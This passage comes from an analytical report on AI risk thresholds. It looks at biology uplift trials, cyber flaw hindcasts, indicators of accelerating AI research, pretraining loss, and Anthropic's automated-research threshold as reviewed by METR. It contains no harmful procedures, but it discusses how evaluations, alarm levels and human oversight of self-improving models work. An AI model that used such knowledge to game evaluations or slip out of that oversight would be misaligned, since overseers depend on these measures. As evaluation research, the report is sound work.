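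GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, though the gain in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. Correcting in this way guards against chance findings but makes it easier to miss a real effect. OpenAI noted that in a test for danger, missing a real effect may be far worse than a false alarm.

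The study also had no agreed figure for how large a gain would be dangerous. It used a score of eight out of ten as a provisional mark of concern, but nobody had shown that people who scored eight could do more harm than people who scored six. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the study is now of interest mainly for these two problems.

Anthropic's later trial did have a threshold. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with only internet access scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 42%, and those with the more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic puts the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, both below the threshold of 2.8.

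Anthropic gives Opus 4's score as 63% ± 13%. If that is a margin of error, the true score could be anywhere from 50% to 76%, and the uplift could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0 times, which includes the threshold of 2.8. Error in the control group's score would widen that range. Sonnet 4's uplift range ends at about 2.1, so the trial was precise enough to place Sonnet 4 below the threshold but not Opus 4.

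A threshold set as a ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If the people with only the internet had scored 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have crossed the threshold. If they had scored more than 36%, no model could have reached it, because scores stop at 100%. This matters because ordinary internet searches are starting to include AI answers, which raise the control group's score and make each new model look less helpful.

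Some developers compare their models with the resources available in a fixed year. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) reports that Anthropic used 2023 and OpenAI used 2021, and warns that a fixed baseline may become unrealistic as other tools improve. It also reports that the Forum's members broadly share one biological threshold, which a model reaches when it gives significant help to people with little scientific training, but that they haven't agreed on what counts as "significant".

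### From the plan to the laboratory

A good plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out. The best evidence on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work comes from a trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

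Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together represent the skills needed to make a virus. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval for ratio |
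|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first row doesn't show whether AI helped. With only nine completions in total, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. The estimate for a typical task combines the results of all five tasks and gives a probability of about 86% that AI helped. However, Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

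The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, while experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have needed roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% by the usual standard of statistical significance.

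Partial progress gave more information. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group got that far. People with AI also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. A developer could track such steps as an early sign of uplift, since they show improvement before many people can finish a task. They are still only an indicator, because people who get further may not finish.

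For a decision about safeguards, the upper end of the interval matters more than whether the difference is significant. A developer that wants to leave safeguards off should show that its trial rules out a dangerous amount of uplift. This trial narrowly rules out a tripling of the success rate but doesn't rule out a doubling, so it would be enough only if the danger level were a tripling or more. This standard rightly encourages larger trials, because a small trial is less likely to meet it. Requiring only a finding of "no significant difference" would encourage small trials, which are more likely to produce that result.

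The upper limit of 2.62 applies to beginners using models from mid-2025. Models have improved greatly since then, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial also supplied the equipment and materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one project. Real attackers would have to get their own supplies and join the tasks together, so the trial doesn't measure the third link in the chain.

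### Did benchmark scores predict the uplift?

Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use automated tests instead. Anthropic published several test results for three models whose uplift it had also measured. For two of the tests, the table gives only the order of the models.

| Measure | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured uplift in planning | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
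| Long virology tasks | third | second | first |
| Virology questions with images | second | third | first |
| Questions on unusual biology | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Knowledge questions (of 33) | 18 | 17 | 17 |

Only the long tasks, in which a model has to work through a whole process, ranked the three models in the same order as the trial. This is weak support for those tasks, because a test that ranked three models at random would match the trial one time in six. The other tests may also deserve some credit, because the uplift figures for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 are so close that their true order is uncertain. The only clear result is that Opus 4 helped most, and it also scored highest on both the image questions and the unusual-biology questions.

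A developer watching only the knowledge questions would have missed the change between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Anthropic considers the scores on these questions unreliable because people marked the answers by hand. The image questions would have set off the alarm for all three models, because each had already passed the alarm level of 22.1%, the average expert score.

Benchmark scores were also a poor guide to laboratory success. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for strong results on biology benchmarks, including the image questions, but beginners gained little from using them. One likely reason is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

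The gain in planning also did not clearly carry over to the laboratory. Opus 4 multiplied planning scores by 2.53, while models of its generation multiplied success on a typical laboratory task by about 1.42. In the formula *outcome = k × indicator^b*, that makes *b* about 0.4. The interval around the laboratory estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, allows any *b* from about −0.3 to 1.0, so the planning gain might carry over in full or not at all. The comparison is also rough, because the two trials used different people and measures, and participants in the laboratory trial could switch between models.

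A better test would repeat the same laboratory trial with several models of clearly different ability. Active Site's trial lumped its models together, so it gives only one data point on how results vary with model ability. Ordinary teaching laboratories might be a cheaper place to collect more, since many beginners already attempt harmless tasks there every year.

### Was Anthropic's precaution a false alarm?

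Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than it had used before, mainly filters that block help with biological weapons and better protection against theft of the model. The company had decided to prepare them after testing Sonnet 3.7, which was below the capability threshold but showed improvement on related tasks. It used them for Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that it had. Anthropic said it might return to the old safeguards if further tests showed they were enough.

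The tests themselves disagreed:

| Test | Alarm level | Opus 4 | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning | 2.8× | 2.53× | No |
| First long virology task | 0.8 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Second long virology task | 0.8 | 0.72 | No |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1% | Above 22.1% | Yes |
| Knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | No |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three | No |

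This was arguably a false alarm. The most direct test, the uplift trial, came out below its threshold. Every plan in that trial contained critical failures, and the outside experts who questioned the model found errors that would have stopped many attackers. The laboratory trial later found at most a modest benefit from models of the same generation, including Opus 4. The filters also wrongly blocked some legitimate work and used extra computing power.

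The other reading starts from the rule Anthropic was actually applying, which was to add safeguards unless it could show they were unnecessary. The uplift trial could not show that, because its margin of error included the threshold. Some outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 was unlike any model they had tested. By the cost-loss rule, if a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as the safeguards and the safeguards would prevent half of the loss, they are worth having once the chance of a catastrophe without them passes 0.2%. No test available in 2025 could have shown that the chance was lower than that.

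The second reading is the better judgement of the decision, because the decision was easy to reverse and its burden was small compared with the possible loss. But that reading doesn't establish whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The absence of an attack doesn't establish it either, because such attacks are rare anyway and the safeguards may have helped. A record of alarms should list this one as unresolved and note what evidence would resolve it.

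That evidence may never arrive. In February 2026, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. It now requires the stronger safeguards for every model at least as capable as Opus 4, and reserves its uplift trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. For the far more capable Opus 4.6, it reported Opus 4's trial result. This is a sensible way to save money, and it can catch a weaker model that the automated tests missed. But it can never reveal a false alarm, and it yields no direct measurements above the threshold. Occasional trials of models that already have the safeguards would provide the missing evidence.

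### Why cyber tests are easier to check

Hacking tests have an advantage over biology tests because real software contains flaws that a model can find and other people can confirm. The programmers who maintain a widely used program can often check a model's report of a flaw within days. OpenAI's Astra found two unreported flaws during its tests, which are real outcomes obtained without harming anyone.

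New software flaws also become public all the time, so testers can keep running hindcasts. A tester can take flaws disclosed after a model's training ended, give the model the unrepaired software and count how many it finds. If it finds 12 out of 20, the hit rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. If the tester adds 20 flaws a month and the rate holds, the margin narrows to about nine percentage points either way after six months. By comparison, Active Site's trial ran for eight weeks with 153 people and produced nine completions.

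The developer can then compare each model's benchmark score with its results on real software. In an invented example, models that score 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a benchmark find 0, 1, 4 and 30 new flaws when given the same programs, tools and time. The benchmark ranks the models correctly, but going from 30 to 70 adds only 4 flaws, while going from 70 to 90 adds 26. If 10 new flaws is the danger level, the corresponding score is somewhere between 70 and 90, and the developer should test more models in that range before setting the alarm level.

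Misses are harder to count when the flaws are new, because nobody knows how many there are to find. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching it twice, and testers can do something similar with two separate searches:

total ≈ (found by first search × found by second search) / found by both

If the model finds 40 flaws, human experts find 30, and 12 are on both lists, the program has about 100 flaws and the model found about 40% of them. The estimated total is too low if both searches tend to find the same easy flaws, which would make the model look better than it is.

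Confirmed flaws are evidence of a model's ability but not of uplift, because an attacker still has to turn a flaw into a working attack and avoid detection, and defenders can use the same model to find and fix the flaw first. Investigators have many more real break-ins than biological attacks to study, but they often can't tell whether the intruders used AI.

Repairs also make the test harder. Once programmers fix the flaws that one model found, only the harder ones are left for the next, so models may be improving even if each finds the same number of new flaws. Testers can give every model the same old version of the software, but later models may have read about its flaws in training. Testing each model on both the old and current versions, and checking the old-version results for signs of memorised answers, would be more reliable than using either version alone.

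## Do signs of faster AI research match real progress?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can depend on a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and OpenAI's can depend on a fivefold speed-up. There is no agreed unit of AI progress, so nobody can measure its pace directly. Developers and outside researchers track how productive staff say they are, how much code they write, how well new models predict text, and how fast discoveries appear in public. Researchers have checked some of these signs, but rarely against the pace of AI progress.

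### What developers believe about their own speed

In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks, randomly assigning each task to allow or forbid AI use. AI made the developers 19% slower, but afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

The developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points. AI tools have improved so much since early 2025 that the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still the best evidence on how well people judge their own speed. METR researcher Kwa (2026) thinks the developers' inexperience with AI explains part of the error. If so, staff at an AI company may be better judges, but no one has run a similar test on them.

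METR's follow-up trial suggests that newer models do speed developers up, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial unreliable now. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and doesn't affect the rest, saving her 25% overall. If she keeps those five tasks out of the trial, the trial will find no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggest, but nobody can say how much larger without knowing about the missing tasks.

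Many developers also now run AI agents on several tasks at once. Suppose a developer used to do two tasks one after the other, taking two hours each, and now does both at the same time in three hours. Each task takes 50% longer, but she finishes both an hour earlier. A trial that times each task would record this as a slowdown. METR has also analysed 5,305 records of its own staff's coding sessions, but only to estimate an upper limit on the gains.

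Surveys avoid these problems, but they rely on the kind of judgement that proved wrong in the 2025 trial. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of the gap between perceived and actual gains. An early look at respondents' public work suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

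If respondents overstated the value of their work by the same factor in both years, the errors would cancel, and that value would still have grown by about half. But they gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later. That figure also covers roughly the same period as the trial, in which AI made experienced developers slower. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, so both results can be right, but that is no reason to trust the size of the survey's estimates.

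### From lines of code to research output

Code is easier to count. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added about eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase as they did between 2021 and 2024, up from 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. METR noted in July 2026 that it is hard to estimate research productivity from code production.

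Kwa tried to do so using standard economic models. The simplest gives:

researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code means each researcher produces about 2.8 times as much research (8^0.5). The share of time spent coding has the same role as *b* in the earlier formula for indicators, and it is a guess based on asking people. A share of 30% would give 1.9 times as much research, and 70% would give 4.3 times as much.

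Kwa also varied how easily code can replace other research work, such as thinking and writing. The uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 across a wide range of assumptions. If code can't replace other work, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets faster, so producing eight times as much code requires an enormous speed-up in coding, which frees many hours for everything else. If code can replace other work, researchers will spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same output. The uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code much more than important code.

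The larger doubt is whether a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task with it (uncertainty range 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.8 leaves a 4.4-fold increase and lowers Kwa's estimate of the uplift to about 2. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, which others at METR dispute.

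Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article. If both percentages apply to the same developers, *b* is log 1.3 / log 2.8, or about 0.25. Eight times as much code would then mean only 1.7 times as many releases. This value may not apply at Anthropic, because a release can contain more than it used to and commercial software is not AI research. But it is based on output data, whereas Kwa's 0.5 is based on an assumption about how researchers spend their time.

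### From one researcher to the whole company

Even an accurate figure for researchers would not give the pace of the company's progress, because experiments need computing power as well as people. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. So Kwa's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the company's pace of progress.

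Combining the two formulas gives the growth in code output at which AI's help would double the pace of research:

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Growth in code output needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 67-fold |
| 50% | 12-fold |
| 70% | 6-fold |

Anthropic's eightfold increase is above the last of these levels and far below the first. The exponents in Greenblatt's formula are also uncertain. A developer that wanted to use code output as an alarm would first need to record how its researchers divide their time, which takes little effort, and then find out how much research speeds up when they get more help, which is much harder.

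The formula can also be used to check staff estimates. In March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was a fourfold gain in their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would be like every technical employee doing four hours of work for each hour they do now. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make research 2.1 times as fast, but Anthropic said a doubling had not happened. Either the staff overestimated their gain, or they meant something else by productivity, or extra work adds less to research than the formula assumes.

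Growth in computing power can also speed up progress without any help from AI. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by the formula multiplies the pace of research by 1.6 annually. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would be about five times as fast, but AI's contribution alone would have barely doubled the pace. A threshold that counts only the acceleration due to AI might therefore not be crossed even when progress had become much too fast for safety work to keep up.

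### What pretraining loss measures

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection, a stage called pretraining. Its loss shows how poor its predictions are, preferably on text it has not seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the piece that came next)

If the model always gives the correct piece a probability of 25%, its loss is 1.39. At 50%, its loss is 0.69. Perplexity is e^loss, which is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second. It can be thought of as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

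*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can measure it before the later stages of training. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and argued that developers should use loss to compare their progress and set shared safety standards (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki, 2026). Under this proposal, each company would agree not to cross a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

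*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR. The figures give the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

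### Why a sevenfold faster fall is not a sevenfold gain

The sevenfold acceleration is a ratio of two rates of decline in OpenAI's loss, so it depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. If the loss had fallen twice as fast before 2026, the same recent progress would count as only a 3.5-fold acceleration. The yearly fall in perplexity went from about 2% to about 14%. Nobody has established how much capability a fall of that size brings, and it could be a great deal.

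Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which the developer rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.

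Capability indexes and loss have disagreed in both directions. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that Epoch AI believes its capabilities index, the ECI, began rising faster in early 2024. OpenAI's loss was hardly moving at the time. Techkoll reports that when the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a matching change. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, which would affect benchmark scores but not loss.

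It is also unclear whether the faster fall in loss will last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI was catching up, mostly through ordinary human work. Averaged over the period since GPT-3.5, its loss has fallen by roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up, though the two companies' figures can't be compared directly because they used different text.

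Some of the pattern may come from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen text is small. It also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether it corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the newer model's loss would look too high, hiding some of the progress made before 2026.

Kaplan says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so it could warn of a dangerous ability before the model is finished. But loss falls only after researchers have found a better method or used more computing power, so it gives no warning that research is about to speed up. It also doesn't show whether people or AI made the improvement. A limit on loss would encourage companies to get more from reinforcement learning, which would make loss a poorer guide to capability.

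### Discoveries that outsiders can count

If AI is speeding up research, discoveries should become more frequent. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for such an increase in public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, using January 2026 as a possible turning point. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

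The clearest change was in reports of software flaws:

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

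A rise in reported flaws doesn't necessarily mean an equal rise in harm. The security company VulnCheck found that the number of reported flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been used in attacks rose by 10%. Attackers may take months or years to use a flaw, so the gap could still close. Some of the rise in reports may come from people spending far more money on looking for flaws.

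METR found that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, but the change was hard to measure. New combinatorics papers on the main preprint site roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but a count of papers has the same weakness as a count of lines of code. Fixed lists of unsolved problems are a better test because nobody can add easy problems to them. People solved 13 of the 100 problems on the mathematician Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. By August 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved two more and half of another. Even if that half is counted as a whole, the chance of at least three solutions in that time at the old rate was about one in nine. Later results have made the acceleration much clearer. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem that METR had counted as open.

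METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of progress in algorithms, the area closest to AI research. One record is a competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The five contributions credited to AI made up a fairly small share of the total progress. Another is the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware, which has risen at about the same rate since 2013. METR found the lack of clear acceleration puzzling because a study in January 2026 had used AI to improve on the best known results for five optimisation problems at little cost.

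AI research may have accelerated inside companies without the public records showing it. Companies have good reason to keep cheaper training methods secret, and Anthropic limits how much its public model Claude Fable 5 will help with developing frontier models. Some of the seven records are also updated too rarely to show a recent change; one gets a single new entry each year. The records therefore can't rule out a doubling in the pace of AI research at a leading company. They do show that a surge in one field is weak evidence of a surge in another, so faster discovery of software flaws or proofs is not a substitute for measuring AI research.

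### How far each indicator has been validated

The table gives an assessment of how well each indicator reflects the speed of AI research. The lead times are rough judgements based on when in the research process each indicator appears, because no developer has a record of past accelerations to test them against.

| Indicator | Direction validated? | Size of change validated? | Level validated? | Likely lead time |
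|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates | No; wrong in the 2025 trial | No | No | Perhaps months, if staff notice AI's help before it produces better models |
| Code output | Partly; releases rose too | No; releases rose far less than coding activity | No | Perhaps months, because code comes before the results it supports |
| Pretraining loss | Partly; it missed much of the progress from 2023 to 2025 | No | No | Weeks to months before a model's release, but none before research speeds up |
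| Software flaws and mathematical results | Only for their own fields | No | No | Unknown for AI research |
| Public records of better algorithms | Partly; they measure research results but omit secret ones | No | No | None; they appear after the research |

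## Did Anthropic's AI research threshold give warning in time?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. METR had just spent eleven weeks at the company studying the same question, and Anthropic had revised its published position several times since February. The record is detailed enough to examine whether the warning came before or after the pace of progress doubled.

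### What counts as a doubling

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities.
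- The new rate is double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models, in each case without significant help from AI.
- Automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Because the threshold uses the word "expect", Anthropic can give warning before the results are in. Comparing progress with the fastest past rate helps prevent a false alarm when progress is only recovering from a slow period.

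Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally uses three times as much computing power each year as the year before and finds methods that make it go three times as far, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At twice the pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

If computing power still triples, better methods have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years' worth (3 × 3 × 3). AI would therefore have to triple the pace of research into methods to double the pace of progress overall.

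Researchers' productivity has to rise further still, because experiments also need computing power. Greenblatt's rough formula from the last section can be combined with Anthropic's example, in which computing power and better methods contribute equally:

pace of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55

overall pace = (1 + pace of research) / 2

| Researcher uplift | Pace of research | Overall pace of progress |
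|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 7.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Doubling every researcher's productivity would therefore speed up overall progress by only about 20%. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 would have fallen short of the threshold even if it was accurate.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on its study of Anthropic, reached a similar range with slightly different assumptions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she estimates that doubling overall progress initially takes an uplift of about 4 to 9. Sustaining that pace takes more, perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

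### A weak survey in February

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6.

METR reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and METR's earlier trial had shown that people judge their own speed badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before then. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic relied heavily on evidence it had not published, including the survey itself and its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

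METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. Anthropic was probably right not to raise the alarm in February, but the survey was weak evidence for that decision, because the results might well have been the same if research had been speeding up. METR recommended a larger sample, more finely graded answers, and other indicators that would change earlier.

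### "Less than a factor of 2" in August

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts Anthropic's public position that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it believed AI had since become a key factor.

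The private version was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

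METR was right about this. The estimate of 1.97 was 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress nearly that precisely. "Less than 2" described the estimate accurately, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a much lower number, such as 1.3.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

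The outcome in August depended on the burden of proof. For Opus 4, Anthropic's standard was to add safeguards unless it could rule out a crossing. Under that standard, its private admission that a doubling was plausible would have been enough to trigger a warning. But the policy requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling, and accepts plausibility only for the doubling's cause.

### Three versions of a prospectus

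Anthropic's position then changed within about two weeks, mostly in documents for its forthcoming share sale. Zinner compared the versions:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in the past; it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
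| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider that this model met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible because a system card assesses one model, while the threshold can also depend on the company's overall rate of progress. Anthropic said it based the determination on that rate and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It added that it was still assessing the data.

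In the first amendment, Anthropic also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. The company was considering changes to its policies to keep people in control.

Relying on expectations is a sensible way to deal with lagging indicators. But a forecast can be checked only if it is specific, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions.

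Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on the page where it publishes its safety policy, so someone who followed only the policy page would have missed the alarm. As of 12 November, the latest dated entry on that page was still the August Risk Report.

### How METR measured the acceleration

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

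Most of the published case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
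| AECI with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out choices such as which models to include. METR's figure of 1.4 falls outside it. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

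METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included all developers. The main analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, which would exaggerate the rise since then. Or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are, in which case the comparison understates Anthropic's progress.

A doubling in AECI's rate of growth may not mean a doubling across all the abilities that the policy covers, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and consist of well-specified tasks. Comparing rates also assumes that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress at a score of 170 as at 130.

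### How the baseline changes the answer

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) estimates the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. The same recent progress would be a 1.6-fold acceleration if the earlier rate was 18, or 2.2-fold if it was 13. METR warned that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

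METR also compared recent progress with the earlier average, while the policy requires a comparison with the *fastest* extended period without much help from AI. If progress over some run of three generations was 20% faster than the average, METR's ratio of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

The acceleration in late 2025 is particularly hard to handle because METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in it. If they did, and the faster progress lasted for three generations, Anthropic should arguably include that period in its baseline. If the baseline were 40% higher, progress would have to reach 2.8 times the old rate, rather than 2 times, to count as a doubling.

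### What unreleased models add

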